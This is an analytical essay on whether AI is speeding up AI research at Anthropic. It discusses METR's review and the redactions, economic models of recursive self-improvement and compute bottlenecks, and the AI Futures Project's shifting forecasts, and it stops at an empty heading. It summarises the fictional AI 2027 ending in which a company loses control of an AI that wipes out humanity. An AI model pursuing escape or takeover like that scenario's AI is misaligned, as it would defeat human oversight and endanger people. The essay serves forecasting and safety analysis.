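In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey as part of its argument that Anthropic's models posed very little risk from automated research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but largely because of other evidence. The same objections apply to polls that suggest AI is powerful, and emoji votes seem even less rigorous than the February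 survey.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has its own problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but cautioned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold increase implies researchers were more than twice as productive. Colleagues at METR disagree, and his mathematics was checked by Claude rather than by a second person.

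A simple version of the argument uses the Cobb–Douglas model from economics, in which output depends on each kind of work according to its share of the total. If coding is a third of research and people write eight times as much code but do the same amount of other work, total output rises by a factor of 8^(1/3), or 2. If coding is half, the factor is 2.8. As Kwa states, this assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the factor for a one-third share falls from 2 to 1.6.

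Models can also make very large gains on well-specified tasks. Tom's Hardware describes a recurring Anthropic test in which models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. The second result is about 17 times the first, but Anthropic's overall progress did not accelerate by nearly that much. Tom's Hardware also notes that nobody had audited the company's figures, which appeared days after it filed to go public.

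### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public claims were generally more cautious than METR's. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) adds that the company had become less confident of this because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa says that version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two", which seems right. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least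 1.5 in September.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Anthropic's August statement was about the effect of AI, while METR's doubling also includes hiring and every other cause. If AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, as METR's 80% guess implies, both statements could be true.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company intends to apply as its models become more capable, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. The 2025 version described this roughly as two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018–2024, in one year. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the threshold "has already been crossed". METR is more guarded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agrees that the models Anthropic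 had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR's ratio alone doesn't show whether progress has met the 2025 policy's threshold, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024, about when the policy's baseline ends. If progress from 2024 to 2025 was faster than the earlier average, as Epoch AI's data suggest for the industry, a ratio below two would be enough to meet the threshold. The answer also depends on how much of the acceleration one attributes to AI.

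Using a different measure, its automation index, Anthropic estimated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a weakness in a measure of what those models can do.

Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure the pace of progress. If the 26% were a share of staff time and supervising Claude took no time, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as much work. Supervision does take time, so the real gain from that 26% would be smaller. If AI does make progress 1.7 times as fast, much of the benefit must therefore come from assistance with work that people still lead, which fits what Anthropic's researchers told METR.

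It is also hard to predict from those two values when Claude will lead most of the work. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026. Todd's extrapolation has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on them.

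Readers can examine the AECI trend and question how METR fitted it, but they cannot examine the estimates of algorithmic progress, several important intermediate measures, the details of possible bottlenecks or Anthropic's forecasts for future models. So the doubling in benchmark growth is easier to check than the claims that AI caused most of it and that nothing is likely to stop it within a year, though those claims matter more for forecasts.

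Mowshowitz suspects that the redacted evidence strengthens the public case. He may be right, since METR's staff reached their conclusions after seeing it. But METR warns that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Outsiders can reasonably give some weight to METR's judgement without assuming that the redacted evidence would convince them.

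Anthropic also controlled part of the investigation. It dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, midway through the investigation and before METR had reached a conclusion. In a few cases it refused to supply information it considered too sensitive. METR points out that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, so it had some reason to soften its criticism.

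Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a plausible reason to withhold a training method, but a less persuasive one for withholding results that don't reveal a method, such as how often Claude completes real research tasks of different lengths. OpenAI has published such figures about its own agents, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, complains that Anthropic has released nothing as detailed. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its scaling policy.

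## Models of AI speeding up its own development

METR concluded that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research. If so, this could lead to further speed-ups, because better AI does more research work, that work produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better AI. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each improvement makes the next one harder. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on which effect is stronger.

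### The simplest model

Let A be the level of a company's software, meaning how much capability it gets from a given amount of computation. L is research labour, K is the computation available for experiments, and g is the growth rate of A. A standard model of research, of the kind that Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI, is:

g ∝ (L^(1−a) × K^a)^s × A^(−b)

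Here a is computation's share in research, so at a = 0.5 equal percentage increases in labour and computation help equally. The parameter s is the return to research effort. If s = 1, doubling both inputs doubles the growth rate of software. If s is lower, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work, the growth rate less than doubles. The parameter b is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. With s = 1 and b = 0.5, a company whose software is four times better needs twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same rate.

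Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

g ∝ A^(s(1−a) − b)

Growth therefore accelerates only if s(1−a) is greater than b. The table uses s = 1 and a = 0.5, so the threshold is b = 0.5. The first doubling of A is assumed to take six months.

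| b | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.2 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6.9 months | 20.9 months | 10.1 years |

At b = 0.3, the formula gives infinitely good software after just under four years. Something would stop this growth before then, but the company would already have improved its software a thousandfold after three years.

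A loop below the threshold can still matter a great deal. At b = 0.7, a fixed human staff with a fixed stock of chips would need about a century for the same ten doublings. Such a loop can also look like one above the threshold for a while, because companies add chips and staff every year. Progress can speed up as AI takes over more of the work, even if it would slow down once chips and staff stopped growing. A measured acceleration like Anthropic's therefore doesn't show whether the company is above the threshold.

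Assuming that L is proportional to A accounts for the number of AI copies but not how good each one is. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats these separately. In that model, better technology gets more AI research out of each chip and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. If a fifth of the work requires people, and every project must complete its tasks in sequence, unlimited copies of the AI would make projects only five times as fast. A smarter AI could take over some of the remaining tasks, so the threshold is easier to reach if software progress makes models smarter as well as more efficient.

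### Cotra's estimate of research labour

The day after METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) used similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She concluded that doubling overall progress takes roughly ten times as much research labour.

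Capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms. The growth of computation had not accelerated, so Cotra argues that algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast as before for overall progress to double in speed. If algorithms had been providing half of all progress, they would have to improve three times as fast, and if they had been providing two-thirds, 2.5 times. She settles on 2–3 times, to allow for speed-ups that didn't come from AI.

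That range seems reasonable. If training compute grows 4.5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, algorithms provide about 42% of progress and would have to improve 3.4 times as fast. If METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration is right, AI would have slightly more than doubled the rate of algorithmic progress. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that hiring or a single breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

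Next, Cotra allows for the fact that researchers also need computation to test their ideas. She assumes that labour and experiment computation are about equally important (a = 0.5, with s = 1). Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2–3 times as fast takes 4–9 times the labour. This step is very sensitive to computation's share:

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.7 |
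|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.7× labour | 4× | 10× |
| 2.5× | 3.7× | 6.3× | 21× |
| 3× | 4.8× | 9× | 39× |

METR's own uncertainty has a similar effect. If algorithms provided half of progress and a is 0.5, making overall progress 1.3 times as fast would take only 2.6 times the labour, while making it three times as fast would take 25 times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra thinks this brings the requirement after several months to "maybe" tenfold. She is open about how uncertain this is, and the increase depends heavily on b. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year and then improved 2.5 times as fast for six months, it would be 2.3 times better than on the old trend. With b at 0.3, the required labour would rise from about 6 times to about 10, which matches Cotra's figure. With b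 at 1, it would rise to about 32 times, which is hard to believe.

The same b determines whether the loop is above the threshold. With Cotra's a and s, the loop accelerates by itself at b = 0.3 but falls far short of doing so at b = 1. So anyone who accepts the tenfold figure on these assumptions has more or less accepted that the loop can sustain itself, at least once AI does all the research. Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation of the compounding leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that ideas will keep getting harder to find only slowly, which METR's public evidence doesn't establish.

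Cotra also notes that her tenfold figure agrees well with the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. But the two figures may not be comparable, because hers means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking, reading and talking. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this speedup by hiring any number of people.

### Davidson's three stages

People concluded from METR's assessment that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected, and that progress will keep accelerating after that even with a fixed amount of computation. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks the evidence supports the first conclusion strongly and the second only moderately (*Updates from METR report*, 2026).

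For the second conclusion, he divides the loop into three stages:

- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did before. Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and he would not have expected that to produce so much extra labour.
- **More labour produces more research effort.** This depends on whether experiments run short of computation. Davidson thinks the link is only slightly stronger than he had thought.
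- **More research effort produces better AI.** Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger, because some of the recent progress seems to have come from progress being easier than before.

In the simple model, the first stage is the link from A to L, the second depends on a, and the third on s and b. Davidson points out that doubting one stage tends to strengthen the case for another. If AI contributed little to the acceleration, the natural explanation is that research effort pays off better than people thought, unless hiring or the growth of computation for experiments also sped up a lot. Another possibility is that benchmark scores overstate the acceleration, in which case none of the stages needs much revision.

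Davidson became more cautious about the second stage. He first wrote that the speed-up ruled out the strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he wrote only that it counted against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps unless computation speeds up too. The later wording is better because the bottleneck argument is about computation for experiments, and METR's confident finding was that *training* computation had not grown faster. If computation for experiments did grow faster, the speed-up is weaker evidence that extra labour alone can accelerate progress.

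Davidson concludes that an explosion "could still go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Two months before METR's assessment, nine economists tried to measure the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and chips. In their model, progress can accelerate this way if the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

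The first is the return to research, which is s ÷ b in the simple model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experiment computation all tripled each year.

The last number is how much capability improves with algorithmic efficiency. It comes from Epoch AI's data on training computation, on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling computation. Either doubling adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 6.5 points per unit on a natural logarithmic scale.

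Nobody knows the middle number, which is how much research effort rises with each ECI point. For the product to exceed 1, that number has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by more than about 15%.

They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold uplift, which is about 9% per point compounded over 16 points (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The authors consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also measures only people's work, and if that accounts for half of research effort, the gain per point falls to about 4%. They therefore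 conclude that the loop was not yet sustaining itself, but was probably getting stronger.

Two of the researchers, writing for METR (2026), call these estimates "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 15% threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year when all gains beyond pretraining are included. If research inputs still only tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate.

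Another way of estimating the middle number suggests the opposite. Under some further assumptions, the number equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much quality matters compared with quantity. Cunningham and colleagues put that measure at 0.15–0.3, based on 2023 research. For the middle number to reach 15%, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI. There is no public figure for this share. OpenAI reported in July that the part of its research computation used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but that part may still be small if it started near zero.

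The November evidence doesn't clearly raise the estimate. If two years' worth of earlier progress is about 30 ECI points, and labour went from no uplift to Cotra's tenfold over that period, the gain is 8% per point for labour and 4% for research effort as a whole. These are practically the same as the September figures, because models improved quickly along with the uplift. (Anthropic's own index may not use quite the same points.)

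The return could be higher for the newest models. Staff reports doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model, according to The Indian Express. If those models were fewer than five points apart, the return for labour would exceed 15% per point. But Anthropic gains five points in about two months at the pace METR measured, and these models were probably further apart than that.

By these estimates, the loop at Anthropic was still too weak in October 2026 by a factor of about two to four. This gap is only limited reassurance, because uncertainty about algorithmic progress alone could change the estimate by a factor of two. The November evidence makes it much more credible that AI is speeding up research, but it does little to show that the speed-up would continue without more chips and people.

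### Whether experiments need more computation

In the simple model, labour can replace computation quite easily. With enough thought, researchers can design better experiments, choose the promising ones and test ideas on small models first. But they eventually have to run the experiments, and if labour can't replace much of the computation, a shortage of chips would hold back even a huge number of AI researchers.

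The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above 1, each input can largely replace the other. The simple model assumes σ = 1. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion on fixed computation would then require ideas to get *easier* to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

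Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation, from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The 27 yearly observations gave σ = 2.58, which means that labour and computation can easily replace each other.

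They then measured computation by the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, assuming that an idea only counts once it works on a model near the size of the best ones. Each of these experiments requires more computation as models grow. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

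Neither estimate deserves much confidence, especially the second. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate mostly reflects changes in headcount. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, which would make research computation nine times training computation rather than a third of it.

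METR's findings provide a different kind of test. The table shows how much faster research would go with more labour but the same amount of computation, if labour and computation start out equally important.

| σ | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 5× |
| 0.8 | 2.7× | 16× |
| 1 | 3.2× | No limit |

If AI labour made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, σ is unlikely to be much below 0.5, and the estimate near zero is wrong. But values of 0.7 and 1 give similar results so far, even though 0.7 caps the speed-up at five times and 1 sets no cap, so Davidson still finds a later bottleneck plausible.

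### Algorithms that need larger models

Some algorithms may help only when a company also trains larger models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5× a year for the largest models but only 1.5× a year for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence against the usual assumption that algorithmic progress helps models of every size equally.

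They illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training computation. With T = 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 has no effect. In this case, once A reaches T, even a million AI researchers inventing better algorithms could not raise capability until the company had more chips.

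Their reply is that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because their employers kept building larger models. A company stuck with a fixed amount of computation would look for ways to use it better, as university researchers already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much improvement there is to find. The objection also matters less while training computation is growing fast, as it was in 2026, and would matter more if growth slowed around 2030.

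AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose training involves two processes that each cost 1 unit, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 2 to 1.1, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvements to that process can never make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. It's most likely where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun fits this, because the agents found some improvements at low cost and then mostly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars.

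### When better AI pays for more chips

Most of these objections assume a fixed amount of computation, but better AI also brings in money, which can buy more chips. In the simple model, the slow case with b = 0.7 would cross the threshold if each doubling of A let the company buy about 32% more experiment computation. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the software loop. The limits on spending and electricity also constrain it, as does local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

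The economic loop also requires AI that customers will pay for. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate soon. An AI company's models could then improve rapidly at mathematics and code optimisation but at an ordinary pace in most office work. Revenue and the supply of chips for the next round of research would grow more slowly than benchmark scores.

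AI companies could reduce the biggest uncertainties at fairly low cost. The best way to test how much the need to run experiments limits progress would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation, but that is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. If managers would gain little from either alone but a lot from both, adding AI researchers without more computation won't speed up progress much.

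## AI 2027 and the forecasts that grew out of it

The AI Futures Project simulates this feedback loop to estimate when its three milestones will be reached: the Automated Coder (AC), the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). In November 2026 its forecasters said they expected a SAR during 2027. "AI 2027", the scenario the group published in April 2025, gives the same date, but for most of the time in between the forecasters had expected a SAR later.

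### The April 2025 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as each of its models speeds up the research used to build the next.

| Date in the story | Milestone |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI does much of OpenBrain's routine coding |
| Mid-2026 | The Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates its computing power |
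| January 2027 | Agent-2, which OpenBrain never stops training, speeds up research further |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder |
| Mid-2027 | OpenBrain makes progress ten times as fast as it would without AI |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher |
| End of 2027 | Superintelligence |

AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines a superhuman coder as a system that does the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. Agent-4 also decides which experiments are worth running, but a superhuman coder doesn't have to. The definition is slightly more demanding than that of an automated coder (AC).

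AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival and loses control of its AI, which wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down long enough to make its AI safe, and a small group of executives and officials ends up with most of the power.

Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion was 2027 when the team started writing in summer 2024, but 2028 by publication. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explains that they kept the earlier date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because changing the story would have been annoying. The most likely year can come before the median because delays could last decades. The other authors' medians fell between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Alexander therefore suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning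 that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly.

The chance of this exact story coming true was much lower. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the group wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%.

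Many readers took the story as a prediction anyway. When the group published later dates at the end of 2025, The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a "doom timeline" that had moved back by about three years, with superintelligence now expected in 2034. It also quoted Gary Marcus, who had called the original "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, disagreed with the timeline but thought it had started useful discussions.

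In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) replied that their views had shifted gradually. Part of the confusion probably came from the group's website, which by default showed results for Lifland's assumptions rather than Kokotajlo's. Readers who compared those results with the date in the AI 2027 story would have mistaken a disagreement between Lifland and Kokotajlo for a change in the group's views. The group switched the default to Kokotajlo's assumptions.

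### Objections to the original timeline model

The forecast behind AI 2027 relied heavily on extending the trend in METR's time horizons until they reached those of a superhuman coder. Critics objected most to the accelerating version, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Like the OECD's similar assumption, this makes the curve reach infinity on a fixed date, and the starting time horizon has surprisingly little effect on that date.

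If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is shorter, a model with a 15-minute horizon would reach one work-year in 34 months. A model with a 15-second horizon, 60 times shorter, would take 39 months, only five more. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the weaker model would need 27 more months than the stronger one. Under the accelerating assumption, the forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and hardly at all on METR's measurements of current models.

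Lifland revised the model in June 2025, which addressed some of the objections. He had never fully trusted its output. The model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but his own median was 2030 because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found. In August 2026 he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The group reported that the new model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one had, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, METR's study of Anthropic called that assumption into question.

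### How the AI Futures Model works

The model starts from the leading company's effective compute. If training computation triples and software becomes twice as efficient, effective compute grows sixfold. The group's website shows effective compute as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with each tenfold increase in training computation adding the same number of points.

Effective compute then determines the share of coding that AI can do, which rises along an S-shaped curve. The model combines AI and human programmers into one quantity of coding labour. This labour and computation together determine how many experiments the company can run.

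In this model, research effort is the number of experiments a company runs multiplied by how much it learns from each one. How much it learns depends on research taste, or skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. If AI lets a company run twice as many experiments and makes each one 1.5 times as informative, research effort triples. That effort improves the software, which raises effective compute, and the cycle starts again, though each further improvement takes more effort than the last.

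An automated coder (AC) can still leave the choice of experiments to people, so the time from an AC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) depends largely on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments well. Lifland and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that a top researcher's taste is worth about four times a typical researcher's. Kokotajlo's estimate of how fast AI's taste improves was 30% higher than Lifland's (3 against 2.3 in the model's units).

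The model also has to extend this scale well past any human. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median is four times as good at choosing experiments, the formula makes an AI nine standard deviations above it 64 times as good (4³), which no data on people can confirm. Even a perfect judge of experiments may well gain much less, because some results are impossible to guess in advance.

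The August version added a delay that the group had left out. A company that discovers a better algorithm has to train a new model with it before that model can do better research. Including this step made very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Setting the level for an Automated Coder

None of these equations specifies how capable an AC has to be. The first version of the model used time horizons to set this threshold. In April, Kokotajlo required an 80% horizon of one year. By August the group saw two serious problems with this method. It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about whether the trend would bend upward.

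The second problem matters a lot. The 80% time horizon would have to double about every two months after METR's March 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview to reach one year by November 2027, Kokotajlo's August median for an AC. If it doubled every four months, it would reach one year in April 2029.

The group came to prefer coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1. If U is the current uplift, V the uplift at which an AC arrives and d the doubling time of uplift minus 1, the wait is:

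d × log₂((V − 1) ÷ (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an AC, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching an AC would then take 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so Lifland and colleagues give a date of May 2028. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of these numbers.

| Assumption | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
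| Doubling time of 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff imply | November 2027 |
| Current uplift of 4, as staff reported in April | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| AC at an uplift of 32, the full model's median | September 2028 |

Uncertainty about how useful AI already is matters more here than uncertainty about the target. Forecasters who agree completely about the trend can still differ by more than two and a half years because they disagree about AI's current usefulness. The lower bound on that usefulness comes from a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downward, since programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff surveys probably overstate it.

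In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI gets closer to doing all the coding, and AI also speeds up the growth of effective compute. Both effects make the forecast date earlier.

The third method uses the leading AI company's annualised revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters guess what that revenue would be when an AC arrives. If it were $1 trillion, a company at $65 billion would get there in about 18 months if its revenue grew sixfold a year, or 30 months if it grew threefold. Doubling the required revenue to $2 trillion would add less than five months at the faster rate. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company reserves for customers, so it could grow a lot without AI getting much closer to replacing programmers.

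For Kokotajlo, all three methods gave nearly the same date, which he took as some reason for confidence. It's a fairly weak reason. The group admits that its members may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. (Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's result before choosing his.)

### How the medians moved

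| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | A new model with less help from AI before full coding automation |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, a lower requirement too |
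| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue added to the model |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 | Mainly METR's study of Anthropic |

The milestones differ, so the table doesn't show one continuous series. Between December and August, both AC medians moved earlier by about two years. In November the group focused on SAR, and Lifland's median for it moved by about three years in one step.

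Most of April's change came from METR's data. The AI Futures Project had adopted METR's new task suite and added three recent models. Kokotajlo then shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The best 80% horizon in METR's table at the time was 90 minutes. On a straight-line extrapolation from there, the shorter doubling time brings a three-year horizon forward by 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings the date forward by another six. His median moved less than this, as expected, because the trend in the model was already speeding up. The medians for TED-AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier.

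In August Kokotajlo mostly accepted the model's estimate. He moved it one month earlier because events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which would put an AC in mid-2027. The newsletter Second Thoughts had objected to an earlier version of this comparison because it relied largely on benchmarks and data centres, while uplift was only 17% of what the story predicted. One of the story's authors replied that revenue had since exceeded the story's prediction.

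Lifland added time for undiscovered errors and for shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. He also suspected that AI's reliability and honesty might become a bottleneck even if its technical skill kept improving.

Until August the group had also been unclear about what it was forecasting. Its documentation implied that the dates allowed for governments or companies slowing development, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed no slowdown. All the later dates assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so some earlier dates may not be strictly comparable with them.

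### The November 2026 forecast

The group received METR's report less than three months after the August update. Lifland and colleagues combined METR's doubling with METR's guess about AI's share, and concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They estimated that this put actual progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

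All of them now expect a SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. A TED-AI might not follow in the same year, and they put the chance of one before 2028 at 35–65%. They published quickly and warned that the analysis might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
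| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation figures | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |

The range of dates is fairly narrow, but the methods share a lot of evidence. Most start from Anthropic's recent progress or from what its staff say about AI, so a mistake about either would move several dates at once. Some also leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late if the data are right.

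The February date is the least convincing. The group got it by running the old model with many combinations of assumptions and discarding the runs that didn't match METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by a much smaller overall acceleration, but this method treats 1.7 as known. If the chance of such a speed-up was 4% beforehand, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one to raise that chance to 50%. A report from people who spent months inside the company could be evidence that strong, but discarding the other runs assumes it is even stronger. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

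In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026, which outsiders can partly check. Unpublished preliminary results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation that tests this skill, support this. They show Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, though only on tasks with verifiable answers. But METR's findings at Anthropic and its test of evaluation design both suggest that AI is still weak at open-ended research. If AI's taste is much worse on open-ended problems than on checkable ones, February is much too early.

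The group looked for what had gone wrong in its model but reached no firm conclusion. Until it reaches one, the simple extrapolations deserve at least as much weight as the filtered model.

### Tadepalli's case against superintelligence in 2027

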